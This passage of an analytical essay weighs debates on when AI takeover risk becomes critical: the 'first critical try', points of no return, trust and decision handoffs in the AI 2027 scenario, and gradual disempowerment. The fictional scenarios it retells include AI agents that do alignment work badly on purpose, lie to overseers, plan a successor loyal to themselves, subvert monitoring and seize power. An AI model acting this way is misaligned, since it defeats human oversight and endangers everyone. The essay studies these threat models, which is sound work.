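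In all three cases, the ten systems become collectively strong enough to take over on the same day. If that day is the critical transition point, we can learn almost nothing from its date about how dangerous it is. The danger depends more on whether the systems share a flaw or would respond to the same events in the same way. There is some reason to expect that they would, because a few companies make the most capable models, use broadly similar methods, and each run many copies of the same model. Counting every copy as a separate safeguard would overstate the protection, since copies of one model are not independent of each other.

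Even for a single system, there may be no exact moment when it becomes strong enough to take over. Carlsmith notes that an attempt to take over has some probability of success. If a company released a series of systems whose chances were 1, 10, 40 and 90 per cent, no fact about the systems would determine which was the first to have a decisive strategic advantage, because that depends on how likely success must be for a system to count as able to take over.

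But an attempt to take control can be sudden even when the ability grows gradually. A commenter under Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) imagines an AI system whose estimate of its chances of success rises by one percentage point a day. The system acts only once the estimate passes some threshold, so every day looks fine until then. Another commenter suggests that a system might try when its chances were only 10 per cent, because it expected stronger AI systems to replace it as the main contender. Such an attempt would be frightening, but it would probably fail and give people a warning.

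### A first try or a last one?

Critics object that the "first critical try" would really be the last of many tries. Companies have already built many fairly general AI systems that could not come close to disempowering humanity, and they will probably build many more before one could. Calling whichever system comes just before disaster the "first try" ignores all the earlier ones. AI systems will also have done much of the research behind that system, so it is somewhat odd to call it humanity's try at all.

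Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that there is a large continuum between powerless agents and agents that can easily take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, because it is too powerful to switch off like a simple tool but couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them. They add that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, without finding a general solution to alignment.

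Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thinks failures would grow in size long before one was fatal. If things go badly, he expects humanity to have "had many shots and missed them all". He points out that the abilities a takeover might need are likely to arrive at different stages.

Some companies now plan for more than one try. Anthropic has published a strategy in which researchers look for signs of misalignment in a model, investigate the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they are supposed to change plans. The strategy makes sense only if the signs appear while the model is still weak enough for people to rewind it.

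In reply to Barak, Yudkowsky argues that steady progress doesn't help in the way his critics think. Whether the change is sudden or smooth, he says, people move from a situation in which they can watch their failures and learn from them to one in which "failure kills the observer". What they learned in the first has to work in the second, where they get only one try.

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thinks the claim of "one shot" depends on a very rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book hardly defends, and that with continuous progress people would have more than one shot. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on such a jump. Both seem partly right. People must carry their methods into conditions where they can't recover from failure, however gradually those conditions arrive. But Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that the methods won't work there, and that certainty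 is hard to explain without a large jump. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly complains that they never explain why they expect such a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study and the first that could be a point of no return.

Much therefore depends on how closely the earlier cases resemble the critical one. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" and says it needn't be severe. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although his friend has never had the chance. Researchers can also run far more experiments on an AI system than anyone could run on a friend, and run them at computer speed.

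But he gives several reasons why AI may be harder to judge than a friend. Researchers may not be able to tell whether a system's behaviour is good even in safe tests, because the work is too complicated for them. They can't see how it would respond to a world that doesn't exist yet, such as one with a cure for cancer. A more capable system also has dangerous options in more situations, so the number of safe tests shrinks just as people need more of them. Finally, a system with bad motives has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it.

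The last of these is the most serious problem for the "last try" objection, because the earlier tries may reveal every kind of failure except the relevant one. Testing a car at low speed usually reveals something about bad brakes, but a dishonest accountant who handles only petty cash may keep perfect books for years. The systems that people catch misbehaving may also differ from the ones they don't catch, so studying those that are caught could give a misleading picture of the rest.

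One commenter under Barak's review takes the opposite view, arguing that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions is not in itself a good reason to expect failure. This is a sound reply to the claim that the gap alone proves alignment will fail. It is less reassuring about an AI's motives, because the machine in the example has none that could make it work differently in Australia.

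Having many earlier tries also helps little if they happen too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the same discussion, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous, but he expects it to be so quick that there won't be repeated cases of an AI system seriously acting against its own company before one succeeds. If he did expect such cases, he says, he would think people had several opportunities to learn how to control systems that strong. So the two men disagree mainly about how many failures there will be and how closely they will resemble the fatal one, which is easier to resolve than whether a critical try exists.

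People might also see the failures and do too little. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that companies now retrain and replace their models so often that early warnings are more likely than older theories of AI risk assumed. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that the term "warning shot" is circular in practice, because people use it only for events that convince them. Barak himself accepts that people could explain the failures away.

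Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that present alignment work is insufficient, which is a more modest claim than calling it irrelevant. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher Will MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it will be insufficient, even if people gain extra time and get help from AI systems nearly as capable as humans. This is a good question, because being unable to test a method in advance is as much a reason to doubt that it will fail as to doubt that it will work. Someone who is merely unsure can still conclude that going ahead is far too risky.

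Surviving the first critical try wouldn't be enough, because companies would go on to build stronger systems, each of which would also need to be safe. If each new generation had an independent 95 per cent chance of being safe, humanity would have only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten generations. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. Carlsmith points out that an early success would be evidence that the method works, and that the safe system could help people make the next one safe. On this view, there is a series of critical tries, and the earliest may be the most informative but isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

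### The date when it is too late

For people trying to prevent an AI takeover, the most important date may be the point of no return, when they can no longer reduce the risk significantly, rather than the day an AI system becomes able to take over. That point could come years before any AI system is visibly in charge. Kokotajlo made this argument in a 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, well before he helped write AI 2027, a scenario that attaches dates to such events. He was thinking partly of people planning their careers, for whom a long course of study is a poor choice if it ends too late to be used.

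He gives three examples:

- A company has a superhuman AI agent that it has not yet released, and nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them of the danger.
- Many limited AI systems are spreading through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing the technology down or keeping it out of positions of power.
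- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously.

In the last example, AI isn't very capable at anything except persuasion and no AI system has a decisive strategic advantage, so the point of no return comes before the first critical try. The order could also be reversed. An AI system might be able to take over but not want to, and people could still have years to make its successors safer. A forecast that gives only one "moment" may therefore treat two different events as one.

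A point of no return also depends on who is trying to turn back and what means they have. Kokotajlo defines his date in terms of a particular "we", the people working to reduce AI risk, and their point of no return may not be humanity's. A small research group might have lost all its influence while a large government could still shut down every data centre in its territory. His example about political opposition is especially sensitive to this difference, because an election or a frightening accident could change what is politically possible.

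Kokotajlo allows that influence might fade over several years rather than disappear in a single day, and he says the fading may even have begun years ago. This is a large concession for anyone who wants to date the transition, and it makes his account compatible with gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no decisive act. But his practical advice still applies. If people's influence over AI fell by a tenth every year, they would have only about a third of it left after ten years, although no single day would stand out as the one on which they lost control.

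## When do humans hand over control in the AI 2027 scenario?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It was published in April 2025 as a forecast, not a recommendation, and has two endings. The monthly detail should make a critical transition point easy to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues also know the hidden goals of every AI system in their story, whereas no real company knows this about its own systems.

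OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents mainly to speed up AI research. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By June most of the company's staff can't usefully contribute to the research. Agent-4 follows in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed.

Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and its trainers could reward honesty only where they could check it. It develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoying constraint. OpenBrain still relies on Agent-4 for cybersecurity and for designing Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

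OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment work when they add random noise to the model, as though it had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. In October, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

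### The race ending

Here the committee votes to continue. At least eight dates could count as the handover.

| Date | What happens | Why it might be the handover |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer help with the research | AI systems do the work that determines what comes next |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 runs the company's security and starts on its successor | Safety now depends on Agent-4's motives |
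| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | People had a clear chance to stop and didn't take it |
| November 2027 | The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy | People knowingly grant it authority |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 starts advising the most powerful officials | The narrator calls this probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of control |
| Mid-2028 | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's advice, and the military takes humans out of the loop | AI systems make the decisions in practice |
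| 2029 | A single system, Consensus-1, replaces the American and Chinese AIs | No rival system is left |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | Nobody can mistake what has happened |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later chose September 2027. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes that month as roughly the point of no return in this ending, after which the AI systems are on a path to take over. This is hard to reconcile with the story, because the two endings are the same until the October vote. If two committee members had changed their minds, the story would have followed the other ending, in which people shut Agent-4 down.

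The narrator's choice, December, is more plausible but also uncertain. Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup then, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. The footnotes add that people still lead in physical capabilities and control nuclear weapons. By the strict standard of a decisive strategic advantage, the date might therefore be somewhat later. September is better described as the month when OpenBrain could no longer rely on Agent-4's weakness and had to rely on its motives, or on somebody noticing that its motives were bad. Somebody did notice, but the committee didn't act on it.

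In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, says that a misaligned AI could start killing humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. It waits because until then it needs people to build its factories and keep its electricity on, even if they have no real chance of regaining control.

All these dates depend on the speed of progress, which the authors think could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster during 2027. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March and Agent-4 follows six months later, in September. At a fifth of the speed, the gap would be thirty months, and Agent-4 would arrive in September 2029. The committee would also have months instead of weeks to make its decision, which might well change how it voted.

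### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. Because the copies can no longer agree on a story, they tell contradictory lies, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models. It then builds a new series, beginning with Safer-1, which is less capable but reasons in English that people can read.

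| Date | What happens | Why it might be the handover |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 runs the company's security, as in the race ending | Safety depends on its motives, until people shut it down |
| November 2027 | The President merges the leading American AI projects under a small committee | Ten to twenty people now control the most powerful AI |
| February 2028 | OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President consults it on foreign policy | An AI system frames the choices |
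| April 2028 | Safer-4 is far smarter than any human, and AI systems wrote most of the case for its safety | People could not tell if it were misaligned until too late |
| May 2028 | The arms race leads both countries to hand "increasing trust to their AIs" | The scenario describes it in these terms |
| June 2028 | AI advisers steer both sides of a summit between the United States and China | Human negotiators observe the formalities |
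| July 2028 | The two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty, which people approve | AI systems decide the most important question in the world |
| From August 2028 | Both countries install chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI | The treaty takes priority over any later human orders |

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, people give their trust to Agent-4, take it back, and then give it to Safer-4 about seven months after Agent-4's arrival. The AI Futures Project claims that the gap between handing over trust and handing over decisions is longer in this ending than in the race ending, but this depends on which handover of trust is counted. The gap is ten months counting from Agent-4 but only about three counting from Safer-4, which is shorter than the gap in the race ending if officials there hand over decisions in mid-2028.

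The date also depends on which humans are supposed to be in control. The American system, Safer-4, is aligned and reports its secret negotiations with China's DeepCent-2 accurately to the White House. DeepCent-2 is misaligned and gives its government a false account, so when both governments approve the treaty, only the Americans know what they have agreed to. The Chinese leaders discover their mistake in about 2030, when their AI systems sabotage their attempts to suppress protests and then help to overthrow them.

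In this ending, the Oversight Committee controls the AI and most Americans don't. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee gives up this power or keeps it permanently. In its account, the real struggle would most likely have taken place in 2028, out of public view. Alexander's launch essay says that successful alignment would by default concentrate power in a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch, which he calls "technofeudalism". For people outside that group, the most important transfer of power in this ending may be the one from the public to the committee.

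The ending also assumes that Agent-4 lets people shut it down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario from the project, explores what happens if Agent-4 resists. If Agent-4 could resist successfully, September 2027 would be much closer to a point of no return, and the committee's vote would matter less.

### Trust and decisions

The project distinguishes between kinds of handoff, which helps clarify some of these dates. In a trust handoff, people rely on AI systems that could seize power if they tried. In a decision handoff, AI systems in practice make the important decisions, even if humans formally approve them. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives a small and a big example of each.

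In an example of a small trust handoff, a programmer uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write most of a program. Tests suggest that the tool could have planted security flaws without the programmer noticing, but it probably wouldn't. In an example of a small decision handoff, the programmer stops choosing how to organise the files, gives the tool a general goal, and accepts whatever it proposes unless they can tell after two seconds' thought that it is insane. Examples of large handoffs are those to Agent-4 in September 2027 and Safer-4 in July 2028. The handoffs on the project's timelines are of this large kind.

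AI systems can make the decisions without having any right to overrule people. The post compares this to a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. In July 2028, the Oversight Committee can still object to Safer-4's proposals, but it has learned not to bother. When it objected in the past, Safer-4 always patiently explained why the objection was wrong, the members came to agree, and the only result was a delay.

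A fairly good test of whether humans have handed over a decision is whether an outsider would need to understand the humans or the AIs to predict the outcome. In February 2028, Safer-3 presents the President with three strategies towards China: hold back, race to win outright, or make a deal. He chooses to race, and an outsider would have needed to know something about him to predict that. By July, the two countries are making a deal that their AI systems negotiated, and studying the President would be much less useful for predicting its terms.

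But the test misses some of AI's influence in February, because Safer-3 wrote the list from which the President chose. A commenter on the post suggests calling this an "epistemic handoff". A president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI system's briefings may in effect have made a decision handoff.

Each kind of handoff can in principle happen without the other. People could keep making all the decisions while relying on AI systems that could overthrow them. The post also allows for AI systems that make all the important decisions but are monitored so expertly that they couldn't take over even if they tried, though this is harder to imagine. Its author therefore thinks of a decision handoff as the more intense kind, which usually comes later.

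The two also require different evidence. People need good reason to believe that the AI systems won't betray them before handing over trust. To hand over decisions, they also need to know that the systems have roughly the right goals. The post compares this to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. An honest candidate who will always obey the board may still take the charity in a direction its members dislike, or take risks that go badly wrong years later.

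The post's main explanation for why anyone would knowingly hand over trust is that the alternatives might be worse. Two countries close to a third world war over AI might believe that AI systems have a better chance of preventing it than they do. They might also use AI systems to enforce an agreement if they trusted each other's systems more than each other's promises. A hospital that gives an AI system control over treatment because the system is more competent than the doctors also has to trust it not to kill the patients.

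Both kinds of handoff are matters of degree. People can trust one particular copy of a system or a large collection of systems that monitor one another. A takeover by these systems might be easy or merely possible. Decision-making can range from a combat drone acting with no human in the loop to an AI making proposals that opinionated people examine carefully and often veto. According to the post, if people put enough effort into this review, they have not handed over the decision at all.

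### Too early and too late

The project expects people to hand over trust too early because companies and politicians will accept high risks. They might automate AI research and integrate AI into the military even though the evidence is compatible with the systems being "misaligned schemers". The project also expects people to hand over decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that human has stopped being useful. In an early example from *AI 2027*, set in June 2027, some OpenBrain employees don't realise that they can no longer contribute, and they harmfully micromanage their AI teams.

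This could produce a "worst of both worlds" period, in which humanity has accepted most of the danger but gets only part of the benefit. AI systems would control their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves, so they would be able to take over. The world would still be full of problems that they could solve much faster if people let them.

The two halves of this prediction don't fit together very well. If people trust the systems while the systems might still be scheming, keeping a human in the loop is not obviously a mistake. In the race ending, slower approvals would have given the committee more time to discover what Agent-5 was doing. The complaint about lateness is strongest if the systems are trustworthy, or if they are already so powerful that approvals no longer protect anyone. The project isn't confident in the prediction either, because a board can sensibly refuse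 to let an honest chief executive decide everything if the board doesn't share that person's values.

### Objections to the distinction

A commenter under *Types of Handoff to AIs* complains that the reason for distinguishing the types becomes clear only when the author predicts "too early" and "too late". The author replies that the post should have mentioned another reason. When he criticises a plan for handing over to AI too soon, he expects people to reply that the AI will stay in the data centre and humans will still make the important decisions. He wants to be able to say that their plan hands over *trust* too soon, because they couldn't answer that by promising to keep a human in the loop.

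A longer objection is that both terms are vague. The critic asks how anyone could automate the economy without doing at least one of the two. The post suggests that a clever scheme in which AI systems watch each other might let an ideal world avoid ever handing over trust. But it also describes one extreme of the trust handoff as diverse AI systems from different companies monitoring one another, which sounds like the same kind of scheme, so it is unclear whether this arrangement avoids a trust handoff or is one.

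If one person says humanity should never hand over trust and another says it inevitably will, they may not be disagreeing about anything. The critic also worries about a "motte and bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Here the safe claim is that AI systems running the whole economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated, and the bold one is that people are bound to do something very risky. Nobody can show that a forecast of a trust handoff by a given date was wrong unless someone defines what counts as a handoff.

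The critic then applies the definition to people. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and the board spends little time watching them. If all workers coordinated against shareholders, they could probably take everything the shareholders own. That is somewhat risky for shareholders, but it would be odd to say they have "handed off trust" to the working class. On some definitions of those classes, the world is already in roughly that position. The critic suspects the word "trust" is misleading here, since employees hold back mostly because destroying their company wouldn't benefit them.

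Finally, the critic doubts that anyone will ever make a decision that clearly feels like handing over trust. The scenario supports this. In September 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 the security work because it is a superhuman hacker and Chinese spies are trying to get in. Nobody votes to make the world depend on Agent-4's motives, and even the October vote is about whether to keep using a product. In decisions like these, people often give away more than they are thinking about.

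In reply to the critic, the author says he likes the comparison with workers and is somewhat dissatisfied with the terms because of it. He doesn't think the concepts are unfalsifiable, but he agrees that they should be easier to measure and asks for alternatives. The critic proposes describing how much oversight remains, how carefully people have designed the controls and checks, and whether power is concentrated in one AI or spread among competing ones. AI systems become harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and competition tempts people to skimp on oversight. Similar problems arise among humans when a country removes the checks on its leader for the sake of efficiency, or a board stops questioning a chief executive it considers a genius.

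The critic's proposal explains some of the scenario better than the binary terms do. When OpenBrain locks the shared memory in the slowdown ending, the copies of Agent-4 remain as intelligent as before but become less dangerous, because they can't easily coordinate and more people are watching them. For the same reasons, workers are less dangerous to shareholders than the definition suggests.

Counting the checks on an AI is a useful measure of human control only if those checks work. By mid-2028 in the race ending, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and four generations of AI agents monitor it, but Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring.

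Another commenter disagrees with the advice to hand over trust only to trustworthy systems. He thinks handing it over may be a good idea even if there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, provided the alternatives are worse. For a full decision handoff to go well, he says, the systems must also be wise enough to handle questions whose answers are very hard to check, and must really be trying to answer them well. He suspects that these requirements will be bigger obstacles than power-seeking. The author replies that people shouldn't treat handing trust to untrustworthy AIs as reasonable just because it will probably happen, but accepts that the two don't disagree by much.

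### How the dates have moved

AI 2027 uses the year its authors considered most likely, but their median forecasts were somewhat later even in April 2025. Alexander said at the launch that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 while they were writing, and they kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change.

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates back during 2025. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following a report in The Guardian, presented this as a change of mind, with autonomous coding now forecast for the early 2030s and superintelligence for 2034. Later that month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out to correct such accounts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, showing that their median forecasts had shifted gradually.

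The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The forecasters now use a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival after October 2070, so the median alone makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

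The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In the scenario, that milestone falls in August 2027, just before Agent-4 causes serious trouble.

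The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives the forecasters' figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by then. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out, METR called the 80 per cent very uncertain, and its public report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

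These dates forecast what AI systems will be able to do, not when humans will hand over control. Since August, they have all assumed that nobody deliberately slows development. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher and still refuse to let it run the company's security or design its own successor unsupervised. The company probably wouldn't refuse for long if a competitor were two months behind, but that is a prediction about how companies behave, which better measurements of AI progress can't confirm.

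Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by HotNews.ro, argues that the "enormous inertia" of the real world will delay complete social change. This is a good objection to the scenario's later dates, because officials, armies and factories all have to adopt AI very quickly in 2028. It is a weaker objection to the September date, because a trust handoff needs only one company to rely on its own system in its own data centres.

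### The scenario and the events of 2026

In August 2026 the forecasters judged that reality was moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* considers the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was much less accurate. In the story, China begins to merge its AI companies' research into one national effort, but the forecasters had seen no sign of this. They also thought Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than OpenBrain is at that point in the story. Their worst error was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, although they suspect they chose a poor measure.

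In August, the forecasters also thought that AI was speeding up software research less than in the scenario. Three months later, they thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. It seems unlikely that the world changed that much so quickly, so at least one of the estimates was probably far off.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals, but several real American companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* therefore gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. This makes it less likely that any one system will be in Agent-4's position, but also leaves a cautious company less time to stop and investigate.

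In the scenario, the public first hears of the danger from a leak in October 2027. In reality, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies publicly asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. According to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), the endorsements followed months of cybersecurity scares and the companies' own loss of control incidents.

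The scenario's authors have published their preferred plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread changes that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan is meant to keep the whole process reversible until then. In *AI 2027*, China offers a pause in November 2027, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning.

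## Can people lose control without deciding to give it up?

In *AI 2027*, people lose control because a committee makes a bad decision and an AI system takes advantage of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any such decision, even if every AI system did roughly what its operator wanted. They take up the drift argument that Kaczynski made in 1995 and add an explanation of why economies, states and cultures look after people in the first place. Their argument has six steps:

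1. Economies, states and cultures currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly by being necessary. Institutions need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and pass on ideas.
3. AI systems become cheaper or better than people in almost all of these roles, and competition punishes anyone who refuses to use them.
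4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to defend their influence in the others.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps can't even keep themselves alive.

A government that treats its nurses badly will face strikes and resignations, whatever happens at the next election. If machines did the nursing, the government would have to worry only about the election. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the protection they get from being needed as workers, because no society has ever had to do without it.

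### Wages, taxes and ideas

Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, supply customers who have money. Most customers have money because they work. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI systems did the work, most customers would lose their wages, and with them their main way of influencing what firms produce.

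This could begin before machines are good enough to replace workers. A student who expects AI to replace accountants has little reason to train as one. Firms will then find fewer accountants to hire and have more reason to buy AI software. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, a decade of rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe from automation.

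People who lose control might still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative* disempowerment when people live well but have a shrinking share of influence, and *absolute* disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and the rest belongs to firms that AI systems run for the firms' own expansion. If people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the firms' wealth by 20 per cent, people will be more than four times as rich after thirty years, but their share of all wealth will have fallen to about 14 per cent. Their share would fall below half in the seventeenth year, even if nothing unusual happened that year.

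Citizens could lose influence over the state if it stopped depending on their taxes. Governments funded by oil can neglect their citizens more easily than governments funded by income tax, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that replaced them with machines would have less reason to fear this. The comparison with oil is helpful but doesn't prove much. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, perhaps because it was one before it found oil, but it also still needs its citizens to work.

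Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition between ideas that need people to hold them. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of culture, a belief could spread without benefiting the people who hold it. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is a fairly weak example because people did the posting, the harm was small, and companies now usually modify their chatbots to prevent such behaviour.

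### Why one institution might not rescue another

One objection is that these systems restrain one another, as when states regulate markets or voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between institutions works equally well in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape the law and public attitudes.

They also argue that measures to protect people can leave them more exposed, which they call shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People have money again, but the government no longer relies on them for its funding. If it later cuts their payments, they can't respond by withholding their labour or taxes. Similarly, a state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains a great deal of power over what they read and hear.

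This is a good argument that redistribution has a hidden drawback, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. Pensioners in many countries depend on the state and do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners also benefit from the sympathy of workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. In a country where almost nobody worked, people would have to rely much more on their votes.

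*Agentic AI* (2026) describes a real but much smaller case of people losing control gradually. Between 2006 and 2011, users and the volunteers who maintained public blocking lists decided which advertisements their browsers blocked. By 2024, an industry coalition had defined "acceptable advertising", and Google's Chrome browser could no longer run the volunteers' lists in full. Users lost much of their say through changes to standards and software that looked technical. But they could still get full blocking by switching browsers, and the power they lost went to Google and the advertising industry rather than to a machine.

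### Collapse after a long decline

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks from *accumulative* ones. A decisive risk is of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by Bostrom's paperclip machine. An accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

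Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. AI-made forgeries have destroyed public trust, governments watch their citizens constantly, and insecure household devices have given attackers new ways to reach power grids. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

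Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "the tipping point", so her account includes a critical moment even though the damage builds up over years. It may also include a second, when society became too fragile to survive the attack, since the same attack on a healthier society might have caused only a terrible month. Unlike the attack, that moment would probably go unnoticed. Kasirzadeh also allows for partial recoveries, so society could become fragile enough to collapse, recover somewhat, and become fragile again. Whether it survived would then depend partly on when the attack came.

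She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from COVID-19, and connections between countries can spread help as well as harm.

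In her scenario, people lose the ability to steer events because the institutions they relied on to do so have stopped working. The AI systems don't end up governing anything, so this is also not much of a handover.

### Does gradual disempowerment have a tipping point too?

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose influence without a cyberattack or any other trigger. But they call this loss "effectively irreversible", so at some stage people must become unable to recover their influence. They leave the location of any "thresholds or tipping points" to future research, which seems right, since their argument does not settle it.

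Loss of control can become irreversible gradually, without a sharp threshold. Regaining influence could get harder each year as hospitals close their training programmes, governments come to depend on AI revenue and fewer people remember how to do the work. How long people could still reverse the process would depend on how much they were willing to give up. A frightened country might accept a larger fall in income than a comfortable one would.

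Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes roughly this view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks the irrecoverable event is at least partly a continuum, but that the idea of a point of no return is still meaningful. He adds that people may already have passed that point, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its r1 model for anyone to use. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that he was wrong.

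*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a less cautious argument. It describes a handoff of decisions to machines in which people still vote and governments still allocate budgets. As institutions lose the capacity to deliberate, they delegate more, which further reduces that capacity. The paper calls the result both self-stabilising and irreversible, but the first property does not guarantee the second. A self-stabilising arrangement recovers from small disturbances, but a large disturbance, such as a war or a revolution, might still destroy it.

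### Would owners and voters keep control?

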